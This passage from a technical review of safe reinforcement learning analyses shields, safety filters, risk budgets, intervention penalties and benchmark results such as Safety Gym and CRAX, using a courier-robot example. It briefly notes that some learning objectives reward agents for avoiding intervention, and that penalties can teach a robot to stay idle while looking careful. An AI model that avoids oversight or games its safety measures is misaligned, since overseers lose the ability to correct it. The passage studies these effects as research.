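A perfect filter therefore stops every action that might take the agent out of the safe set and changes nothing else. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, and that every training run starts inside the safe set. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that the reward function and transition probabilities don't change over time. Under these assumptions the agent never leaves the safe set, even during training. An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided it still explores enough with the filter in place. The optimal policy it learns, executed through the filter, is the zero-risk optimum.

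The proof compares two Bellman equations. With the filter in place, the best attainable value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. It never produces an unsafe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The equation is therefore the same as

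$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\},$$

and with $\gamma$ below 1 it has only one solution. To connect this solution to the zero-risk problem, Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can be certain of avoiding failure once it is outside the safe set. Restricting the agent to safe actions therefore rules out no policy that is certain to avoid failure from every state in the safe set. The argument also covers imperfect training, since a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best value in the filtered environment is within $\epsilon$ of the zero-risk optimum.

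The courier robot's rewards aren't discounted, but its runs end after 20 steps, so the same comparison applies, starting from the last step and working backwards. A correct shield stops the robot from driving past the vase, so the task optimum, which returns 7, is no longer available. The best remaining behaviour is the long route, which returns 4.

Oh and colleagues conclude that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. This is true relative to other policies that never fail, but the courier still loses 3 on every run compared with the task optimum. A shield is therefore a poor choice for preventing damage that the owner would accept for a large enough gain, such as breaking a vase that costs only 20 to replace.

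### How a shield loses the optimum

The first Bellman equation holds for any fixed filter, even an imperfect one. The agent learns the best policy among those the filter can execute, which may not include the zero-risk optimum if the filter blocks too many actions.

Suppose the courier's designer simplifies the map by dividing the floor into regions of four squares and marking a region as unsafe if any square in it is. One square of the long route is in the same region as the vase, and the robot can't go around that square. The shield now blocks both routes, so the best policy is to wait, which returns 0. The designer sees that the robot never breaks anything and that the algorithm has converged correctly, even though wrongly blocking one square has removed all the value of the task.

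Coarse abstractions are still attractive because they keep the game small. When Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield for a simulated car driving round a block, the shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. Their program built the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The crude shield allowed enough good behaviour in that task.

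The abstraction can also leave something out. If it doesn't include the vase, the shield allows the short route, and a well-trained robot takes that route on every run because it gives the most reward. The shield guarantees safety only in environments that fit the abstraction. In the game used to build the shield, any event that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the agent, so the shield may allow any action afterwards.

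The shield's rules can also be flawed. Suppose the shield stops the robot from moving whenever its front camera detects a vase within a metre. The robot can still reverse past the vase, as it did under the penalty on sightings.

For complex robots, nobody can compute the safe set exactly. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while their simulated robots had at least 40 observations. So they trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, along with a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure. They used these to build two filters.

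The value-based filter overrides the agent if the network's estimate is too low. It can mistakenly let a dangerous action through or block a useful one. A stricter threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through but blocks more useful ones. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the robot comes safely to a stop. If the simulator is accurate, a weak fallback policy can only cause unnecessary blocking, because it may fail to stop the robot where a better one would have succeeded. In the reported tests, the value-based filter let some violations through and the rollout-based filter let none through. But a filter that blocks unnecessarily isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy under it is the zero-risk optimum.

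### Shields that carry a risk budget

If the designer accepts a breakage probability of 0.05, an ordinary shield is too strict. It blocks the short route completely, so the agent gets a return of 4, while the optimal policy within that risk bound gets 5.5.

A simple relaxation allows any action whose risk is below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because the shield doesn't count the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a corridor has five vases, the robot breaks each with probability 0.04 as it passes, and it can stop after any of them. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield lets it pass every one. The chance of breaking at least one is $1 - 0.96^5$, or about 18%.

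Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making the remaining risk budget part of the state. Their program first computes $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from $s$. A failed state has $\beta = 1$. The agent starts with a budget $q$ equal to the permitted probability of failure. At each step it picks probabilities $x_a$ for the actions and a new budget $\alpha(s')$ for each state it might reach next, subject to

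$$\alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \alpha(s') \le q.$$

The agent may therefore divide its budget between possible futures, as long as each future gets enough to be feasible and the average doesn't exceed the current budget. Because the budget never rises on average and a failure uses 1 unit of budget, the probability of failure can't exceed the starting budget throughout training.

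The courier robot starts in its bay with a budget of 0.05. Driving past the vase on the short route requires a budget of 0.1 at the square beside it, and the long route requires none. If the robot takes the short route with probability $x$, then $0.1x \le 0.05$ must hold, so it can take that route on at most half of its runs.

Under a fixed penalty, the half-and-half policy could at best tie with the two routes. Here the agent can choose that mixture as a single action. It can no longer always take the short route, and the mixture beats the long route by 1.5. The paper proves that the enlarged problem always has an optimal policy that picks one such action in each state, and that this policy solves the bounded-risk problem when the values of $\beta$ are exact.

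If $\beta$ is approximate, the policy is still safe but may have a lower return. Suppose the program overestimates the long route's risk as 0.02. The condition becomes $0.1x + 0.02(1-x) \le 0.05$, which allows the short route on 37.5% of runs, for a return of 5.125 and a true breakage rate of 0.0375. The return approaches the optimum as the estimates improve, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate, so a designer can't use it to determine how accurate the estimates have to be.

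The method requires known transition probabilities, but only for the parts of the environment that affect safety. In a version of Pac-Man, the shield tracked the player and the ghost and ignored the coins. That still left more than 100,000 states, which the program could handle. The budget and extra choices also make the learning problem larger, and shielded agents usually learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded ones.

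In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extend the idea to rules that nest one probability inside another. For example, a designer could require that, with 99% probability, the robot stays in states from which its chance of breaking a vase is at most 5%. Their shield likewise blocks probability distributions over actions instead of individual actions, and they prove that it permits the best policy that obeys such a rule.

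### Learning the risks instead of knowing them

An algorithm called ProSh drops the requirement for a model. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, train a network, the cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost that can follow each action. When the agent proposes a mixture of actions that would exceed its budget, the shield blends in just enough of the action that the critic rates safest. If $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error, the expected cost is at most

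$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the possible excess is 200 times the error. To keep the courier within 0.01 of its limit, the critic would have to be accurate to 0.00005 for every state and action, including those the robot has hardly tried. A network has no such accuracy early in training, so the bound is more useful for showing what the safety depends on than for certifying a particular robot.

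The near-optimality guarantee covers only deterministic environments. In these, some policy that the shield allows earns at least as much as the bounded-risk optimum, if the starting budget may exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks with $\Delta$. The guarantee doesn't extend to random environments because ProSh gives the same spare budget to every state an action might lead to.

The two buildings from the previous section show the effect if chance decides where the robot works each day. The best policy under the combined limit takes the short route only in the first building, where it gains 3 instead of 1, for an average gain of 1.5 per run. ProSh has to give each building a budget of 0.05, so the robot takes the short route half the time in both and gains only 1 on average.

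A designer with some data can instead estimate the transition probabilities and build a shield from them, but relying on point estimates is risky. If the robot breaks 8 vases in 100 test runs on the short route, a shield built on an estimate of 0.08 allows that route on 62.5% of runs. If the true probability is 0.1, the breakage rate is 0.0625, which is above the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability and requires the budget to cover the worst value in it. If the data put the short route's risk between 0.02 and 0.2, the robot may take that route on a quarter of its runs. It then returns 4.75 and breaks a vase on 2.5% of its runs. The paper proves that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every value in the range. As more data narrow the range, the allowed policies approach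 the set that is safe under the true probabilities. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges, so if they contain the true values with 95% confidence, there is up to a 5% chance that the shield is built on false limits.

This approach needs data collected before training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) collects the data during training and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. It assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A cautious shield can then keep blocking an action that is safe enough to allow. Suppose the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 0.15, which should include the short route. Without data, a risk close to 1 can't be ruled out, so the shield blocks the route and the robot never collects data on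 it.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore also test optimistic shields, which use the lowest plausible risk instead of the highest. These let the robot explore, but it may break vases before the shield learns to stop it. Their shields also ignore the risk already taken to keep the computation manageable, so they have the weakness shown in the corridor example. A risk budget would avoid the courier's deadlock. Even if the robot had to assume the short route always breaks the vase, a budget of 0.05 would let it take that route on one run in twenty.

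### What the learner makes of a correction

Suppose the robot proposes the short route, but a post-posed shield makes it wait instead, and the run's return is 0. What the robot learns depends on which action the program stores with that return.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study such cases with a modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with an extra rule, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. They apply several standard algorithms to it. One is Q-learning, which after each step moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

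$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

In their version, $a$ is the executed action, and the maximum is taken over all actions, including those the shield would block. The expression does not depend on $P_A$, so its solution is the optimal policy for the environment without the shield, and the agent keeps proposing the actions that policy chooses.

This causes a problem for the courier when the fallback is waiting. Suppose the robot learned before the shield was installed that the short route returns 7. Each time it proposes that route, the program records that *waiting* returned 0. The estimate for the short route stays at 7, so the robot proposes that route again on the next run. If the program instead stores the proposed action, it records that *the short route* returned 0, and the estimate soon drops below the long route's 4.

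| Action the program stores | Learned value of the short route | Route the robot proposes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executed one (waiting) | 7 | Short | 0 |
| The proposed one (short route) | 0 | Long | 4 |

Langlois and Everitt's result and the theorem of Oh and colleagues are both correct, although they seem to conflict. Under the theorem, any convergent algorithm, including Q-learning, finds the zero-risk optimum. In the theorem's filtered MDP, an action is a proposal, and the filter helps determine what happens next. Langlois and Everitt note that recording the action before modification makes the correction part of the environment. This holds only if the correction depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state, as it does for an ordinary shield.

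Their convergence theorem also requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state. A strict shield never lets the robot take the short route, so a robot that trains behind one from the start never updates its initial estimate of that route. If the estimate starts at 10, the robot proposes the short route forever and gets a return of 0. If it starts at 0, the robot may learn the long route by luck. The theorem fits better when the shield corrects the agent only occasionally, or when the agent has already trained without corrections.

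Ranking its actions helps the courier robot, because the shield can then fall back on the robot's second choice, the long route. But a learner that stores only executed actions still overvalues the bay. If a second job safely earns a reward of 5, the robot turns it down for a delivery that it values at 7 but that earns only 4. To prevent this, the program can take the maximum in the update over only the actions that the shield allows.

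Adding a shield after training creates the same problem as ignoring corrections. The courier's trained policy proposes the short route, the shield makes it wait, and the parcel stays in the bay. Nothing unsafe happens, but the courier has to train with the shield in place to learn the zero-risk optimum.

Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore corrections. If a safety driver corrects a car only during training, the car shouldn't learn to depend on the corrections. But ignoring a lasting change is a mistake. In one test environment, an agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. A Q-learning agent ignored this effect and drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt also show that some learning objectives reward an agent for avoiding intervention, so the choice of algorithm matters to anyone who relies on an overseer.

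### When different proposals have the same effect

For actions such as speed or steering angle, shields often use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the safe limit near a vase is 1 metre per second, the robot moves at that speed whether it proposes 1.5, 3 or 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026).

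Aliasing doesn't lower the best attainable return, but it can keep a learner from reaching it. Many algorithms improve a policy by checking whether a slightly different action would have been better. Suppose the ideal speed is 0.8, because driving more slowly saves energy. A robot that proposes 0.9 can tell that going slightly slower is better. If it proposes 3, the shield reduces its speed to 1, and proposing 2.9 gives the same result, so the robot can't tell that slowing down would help. With several controls, the learner loses only the information about moving directly towards or away from the safe region, and can still learn to steer along its edge.

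The size of the problem depends on where the program puts the projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the learner relies on a critic, a network that estimates returns from experience, and the critic has to learn the flat region from data. If the projection is the last layer of the policy, the program calculates the projection's slope exactly, and that slope is zero in the blocked direction. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this design could match or beat the one with the projection in the environment.

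The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, $k\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert$. The penalty is then $2k$ for a proposal of 3 and $1.9k$ for one of 2.9, so slowing down reduces the penalty. A constant penalty would be the same for both proposals, so it has the same weakness as the flat collision penalty in Hao's experiment. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier comparisons, including tests on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or none.

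### Charging for interventions

With a perfect filter, a safety term that penalizes corrections doesn't lower the return of the zero-risk optimum, however large the penalty. The agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it directly, so this policy never triggers a correction. Every other policy's return stays the same or falls, so the penalty can't make another policy better than this one. The penalty only breaks ties, by making an unsafe proposal worse than directly proposing the safe action that would replace it.

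This argument requires that safe behaviour is not penalised, and false alarms break that condition. Suppose the courier's long route passes three glass doors, and the shield mistakes each reflection for a vase. It raises an alarm, checks again and lets the robot through. If the designer sets a penalty of 1.5 per alarm, the long route returns $4 - 3 \times 1.5 = -0.5$, and waiting becomes the best policy. Any penalty above 4/3 has this effect. The number of alarms would then fall to zero during training, which would look as if the robot had learned to be careful. A penalty based on the size of the correction would be zero here, because the shield leaves the robot's moves unchanged.

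A penalty that doesn't change the optimal policy may still slow learning. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a 15 by 9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving agent. The only version that found the best path submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. The same robot with a penalty settled on a worse path, but so did a robot without a penalty that submitted only one action. Since their model of the grid was exact, the penalty should have left the best path optimal. Probably these robots hadn't finished learning, and the ranking helped because it let the robot update several estimates after each step.

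### Taking the shield away

A robot that trains behind a shield never experiences what the shield prevents. Suppose the courier's shield sends the robot along the long route whenever it proposes the short one. Both proposals then return 4, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. If it happens to settle on proposing the short route, it breaks no vases with the shield on, but breaks one on one run in ten with the shield off. A designer who switches the shield off after thousands of clean runs would be relying on the robot having happened to settle on the long route instead.

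Penalising corrections reduces this danger. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing the short route returns 3.9 and proposing the long route returns 4, so an exactly optimal policy is safe without the shield. But trained policies are rarely exactly optimal, and one that falls 0.1 short could propose the short route every time. The policy may also propose unsafe actions in situations that seldom came up in training. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training whether or not they penalise corrections, and Oh and colleagues prove their guarantee for the policy and the filter together.

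## What benchmark comparisons show

We can work out the courier's best behaviour under any penalty, limit or shield because it has so few sensible options, but nobody can do this for a legged robot in a cluttered room. Researchers therefore train agents with different methods in the same simulated environments and compare how much reward they earn and how often they act unsafely. Penalties that adjust during training have kept agents within a safety limit more reliably than a fixed penalty. Shields have prevented the most failures when they had a good simulator. The results are much weaker evidence about which behaviour is optimal under each method.

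### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many of these environments descend from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), where a robot has to complete a task in a room full of things it should avoid. The layout changes at the start of every run, so the robot can't memorise a route. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe three robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Point turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot's task can be to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a goal.

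The robot has to avoid things such as vases, pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards, which are circles on the floor that it can drive through. The program gives a cost of 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe, and records this cost separately from the task reward. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run, so an agent reported as safe can spend 2.5% of its time in a hazard. The cost also covers only what the designers chose to include. In the easier constrained version of the goal task, for example, hitting the vase adds no cost.

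Ray and colleagues report three measures: the average return per run, the average cost per run, and the average cost per step over all of training. The last includes accidents that happen while the agent is learning, which matters if it trains on a real robot. Each task also has a version with nothing unsafe in it, so researchers can check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the suite to multiple agents and to agents that see only camera images, and comes with 16 algorithms. It also has tasks where a robot incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of the costs varies by task, so a cost limit of 25 is stricter in some tasks than in others.

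The navigation tasks include a shaping reward, which the robot gains by moving closer to the goal and loses at the same rate by moving away. A detour round a hazard therefore takes longer but doesn't reduce the total shaping reward.

### Fixed and adjusted penalties

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, rebuilt tasks of this kind to run on graphics processors and trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one new task, a humanoid has to move forwards under a low ceiling, and in another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the floor. Each agent trained for 500 million steps in each of ten independent runs, which used different random seeds.

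Most of the algorithms build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. For each level, the table gives the number of tasks, out of eight, on which the final policy kept its average cost below the limit of 25. A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among the methods that stayed below the limit, and there were 24 wins available.

| Method | What it does with the cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Wins |
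|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward as a fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a more responsive rule | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty coefficient after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
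| FOCOPS | Bounds the expected cost at each policy update | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

PPOCost met the limit on seven tasks at the lowest level but only two at the highest. We would expect this from a fixed penalty, because a harder level changes how much reward the agent has to give up to avoid each unit of cost. A penalty that was high enough before may now be too low. If building work reduced the return of the courier's long route from 4 to 2, the penalty needed for a broken vase would rise from 30 to 50, and a robot with a fixed penalty of 40 would go back to the short route. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the breakages fell. PPOLag, which uses one, met the limit in 23 of the 24 cases.

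A heavier fixed penalty would probably have kept more of the hard tasks below the limit, at some loss of reward on the easy ones, so the comparison doesn't show that every fixed penalty would fail. PPOLag's record looks less impressive once reward counts, since it won only twice. P3O won eight times, although it broke the limit in seven cases.

PPO ignores the cost, but it still won on two of the level 1 tasks. Its trained policy stayed below the cost limit on both, so a constrained method had nothing to correct. A designer reading such a table should first check whether the unconstrained agent met the limit, because a task where it did tests learning rather than safety.

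Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted to each limit, and lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased reward. This fits the theory, in which the best return is a concave function of the limit.

Final results can leave out a good deal of unsafe behaviour during training. Of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked during training on level 1, P3O learned fastest on average and generally overshot the limit most. On a humanoid with a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself, although it finished training within the limit.

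How well a fixed penalty performs also depends on which sizes researchers try. The penalised agents in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lose either 1 or 1000 for each step that ends outside a set of safe states. With a penalty of 1, the courier would take the short route. With a penalty of 1000 and the occasional random actions described earlier, it would learn to stay in its bay. Someone who tested only those two values would conclude that penalties don't work for the courier, although any penalty from about 35 to 800 would work.

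The same paper handles exploration more carefully. Its penalised quadrotor agents and those trained with the paper's own method both start from a policy that already flies well, so a heavy penalty is less likely to stop an agent from learning the task.

### The 2019 results

The first Safety Gym comparison gave constrained methods much of their reputation. Ray and colleagues tested PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which recalculates its penalty coefficient at every update to keep the policy within the limit. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds. The table gives averages over the 18 environments that contain something unsafe, as a fraction of PPO's result. Excess cost is the cost above the limit of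 25.

| Method | Return | Excess cost at the end | Cost per step over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian agents removed almost all of the excess cost but lost about two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. This result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation errors in environments harder than the earlier ones.

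Massiani and colleagues cite this comparison in favour of penalties, but no agent in it had a fixed penalty, so it doesn't support fixed ones. The successful agents adjusted their penalties throughout training. Ray and colleagues argue against fixed penalties because the right size is hard to choose before training, and they cite several papers that report this problem, including the CPO paper.

The averages also hide large differences between environments. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51% of PPO's return at level 1 and 15% at level 2. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, it kept about 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian kept none. A higher return was possible within the limit. Suppose an unconstrained Doggo has a cost of 300 per run, near the top of the range in the published plots. If standing still has almost no cost, a policy that behaves this way on one run in twelve and stands still on the others meets the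 limit, with an average cost of 25, and keeps about 8% of the return. The bounded-risk optimum must be at least that good, so both Lagrangian agents fell short of it.

Ray and colleagues likewise concluded that the constrained algorithms had trouble learning to walk safely. The calculation is useful because it requires only the unconstrained agent's results and a harmless fallback. An agent that does worse than this mixture of the two has failed to solve its constrained problem, whatever the true optimum is.

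### A learned failure penalty against constrained methods

The Minmax penalty, which an agent sets from its own value estimates, outperformed constrained methods in one demanding test. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot has to reach goals among hazards, so that touching a hazard ended the run with a reward of −1. They then trained TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and TRPO with the Minmax penalty, using ten seeds for each.

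TRPO and the two constrained methods earned high returns, but their runs were short and often ended in a hazard. The Minmax agent failed far less often but earned less. The researchers attribute the lower return to the bonus for moving towards the goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because a robot that takes a detour regains any distance bonus it loses. More likely, the detours took time, so the robot reached fewer goals in its 1,000 steps.

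In this version, a run can contain only one accident, so the usual limit of 25 would allow an accident on every run. The constrained agents instead used a limit of 0, which worked best of the values tried. All of the safety methods then had the same objective of avoiding accidents altogether.

With a limit of 0, a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, because the average cost can't be negative. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore applies a failure penalty that grows as long as accidents continue. With enough training, the penalty should pass whatever threshold the task requires. The agent's high failure rate suggests that the penalty grew too slowly or that the policy didn't adjust to it well. It isn't evidence that the constrained problem has an unsafe optimum.

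Plain TRPO is in effect the fixed-penalty agent here, since a collision loses it 1 plus any reward it could have earned later in the run. It failed often, which is consistent with a penalty of 1 being too small for this task. Without tests of several larger fixed penalties, we can't tell how much of the Minmax agent's advantage comes from learning the penalty and how much from the penalty's size.

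### Filtered agents against unfiltered ones

Oh and colleagues tested their safety filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. In Goal, the robot must reach a fixed position without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it must drive fast along a circle inside the wall. The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Oh and colleagues compared them with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, whose runs ended at the first violation. They used five seeds and compared the agents after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

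Agents using the rollout-based filter, which simulates what would follow each action, had no violations in either task. Agents using the value-based filter, which relies on a network's estimate of safety, had some violations, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as plain SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps, but caught up when it trained until it converged. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than all the others, including CPO after its extra training.

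A filter only removes behaviours, so it can't have raised the best attainable return in that last result. Plain SAC could have driven exactly as the filtered agent did and earned the same return, so it must have stopped short of the best policy available to it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive attempts near the wall, which left more useful experience to learn from. This is a good reason to use a filter, but it concerns learning, not the optimal policy.

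CPO's slow convergence is also hard to attribute to its constraint, because CPO needs fresh experience for each update, while SAC can reuse old experience many times. Ray and colleagues trained CPO for 10 million steps with the same type of robot, a hundred times as many as it had on Goal here. A version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier would have been a closer comparison, since it would have differed from the filtered agents mainly in how it handled safety.

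The filtered agents also had help that the others lacked. The researchers had trained the filters' fallback policy and safety network beforehand, and the count of zero violations excludes any accidents during that training. Over 100,000 steps, the rollout-based filter could also use about 10 million simulated steps to inform the agent's decisions.

Other shields receive similar help. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built one for robots whose friction or mass can change from run to run. It predicts the next state by combining functions trained in advance, and it adjusts the combination as the robot moves. They report a better trade-off between return and safety than their baselines achieved, including under conditions absent from training.

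Using a model is not a flaw in a shield, and a company that already has an accurate simulator of its robot should use it. But a company without one can't expect the same results, and the comparison should include the cost of building the simulator.

### Moved optimum or poor training

When a safety method earns less reward than another, the safety term may have moved the optimum, or the agent may have trained badly. The true optimum is seldom known in benchmark papers, so their comparisons can't directly show which happened. Sometimes, though, a better result under the same rules shows that the agent trained badly.

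The CRAX experiments contain several such cases. On the block-pushing task, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O initially earned between 25 and 34. Lowering the PPO setting that controls how far the policy can change in an update raised all three to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. This setting doesn't affect the reward or the limit, so the best policy was the same before and after. A designer who had seen only the first results might have concluded that the limit made the task almost impossible.

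On the task with the low ceiling, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier reached a reward of 4,988 and PPOLag reached 2,719, with both staying below the same limit. PPOLag therefore fell at least 2,269 short of the reward achievable under that limit.

Results also depend on whether agents first train without the limit. On the hardest version of a task where a two-legged walker must avoid stepping in hazards, agents that trained with the limit from the beginning were overcautious and left much of their allowance unused. Agents that first trained without the limit, then with it, used more of the allowance and did better. But the same approach made most methods exceed the limit on a robot-arm task.

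Weak learning can also make an agent look safe. In the low-ceiling task, plain PPO stayed below the cost limit while plain SAC exceeded it, although neither algorithm used the cost in training. PPO's low cost on that task may therefore come from the particular policy it happened to find, and a better algorithm or longer training could produce a policy with a higher cost.

Random variation between training runs also complicates the comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. The interval extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. On the hardest environments it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy.

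Using only a few seeds can give false confidence. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The 2019 comparison used three seeds per environment. Its main finding was that Lagrangian agents had far less excess cost than the others. That difference is large and averaged over many environments. A small difference between two methods on one task would be much less reliable.

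### One ranking for different aims

Rankings also depend on what the designer wants. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it. With a limit of 25, an agent that finishes its task at a cost of 26 ranks below one that stands still. That makes sense if the limit is a firm requirement, but not if somebody chose 25 because other papers use it.

The courier shows how much the rule can matter. The last column subtracts the expected damage, at 20 per vase.

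| Policy | Task return | Broken vases per run | Return minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 7 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Half and half | 5.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Long route | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each policy is best for a different design aim. A leaderboard with the limit of 0.05 would rank a perfectly trained zero-risk agent lower because it earns 1.5 less, and would disqualify an agent that had correctly learned the penalty for breaking a vase.

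In most comparisons between shields, penalties and constraints, the methods have different goals. A perfect filter aims for zero failures, while CPO aims to keep average cost below a limit. If CPO has more violations than the filtered agent, it may still be doing what its designer asked. It is fairer to judge CPO by whether its average cost met the limit and how much reward it earned within that limit.

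Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey's *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares a new method, IP3O, with existing ones on robots that have to run fast without breaking a speed limit. FOCOPS and another constrained method earned more reward than IP3O on two of the robots but exceeded the cost limit of 25. Hazra and colleagues reasonably count those results against the two methods, since all the methods had to meet the same limit.

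IP3O can miss that target in a different way. It penalises an average cost above the limit, as other methods do, but also gives the agent an incentive to stay below it. For a cost $J_c$ below the limit $d$, the incentive is

$$\eta\,\alpha\left(1 - e^{(J_c - d)/\alpha}\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets how far the incentive extends. The paper states that any large enough $\eta$ recovers a solution of the constrained problem. The courier is a counterexample. With a limit of 0.05, $\eta = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the half-and-half policy scores 5.5 and receives no incentive. The long route receives an incentive of about 1.97 and scores 5.97, so the robot never takes the short route. The incentive has moved the optimum from the bounded-risk target to the zero-risk one.

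The effect depends on the scale of the costs. In a task with a cost limit of 25, the same $\alpha$ would normally shift the best average cost by less than 1, too little to notice. In a task where costs are rare, the shift could be as large as the limit itself. The benchmark would then show a very safe agent with a somewhat low return, and a reader couldn't tell that the agent was solving a different problem.

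### Problems small enough to solve exactly

In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a program can calculate the optimal policy for each safety term directly. Because this involves no learning, any failures come from the reward, and longer training couldn't fix them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues did this with the four-state chain from the discussion of failure penalties. They found the optimal policy under several penalties and levels of randomness using value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. A penalty based only on the length of the task gave unsafe optimal policies when moves failed very often.

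The lava grid results, averaged over 70 runs, show how penalties affect an actual learner. The grid is also small enough to solve exactly, and using both methods would separate the two kinds of failure. The same approach would work on the side-effect gridworlds.

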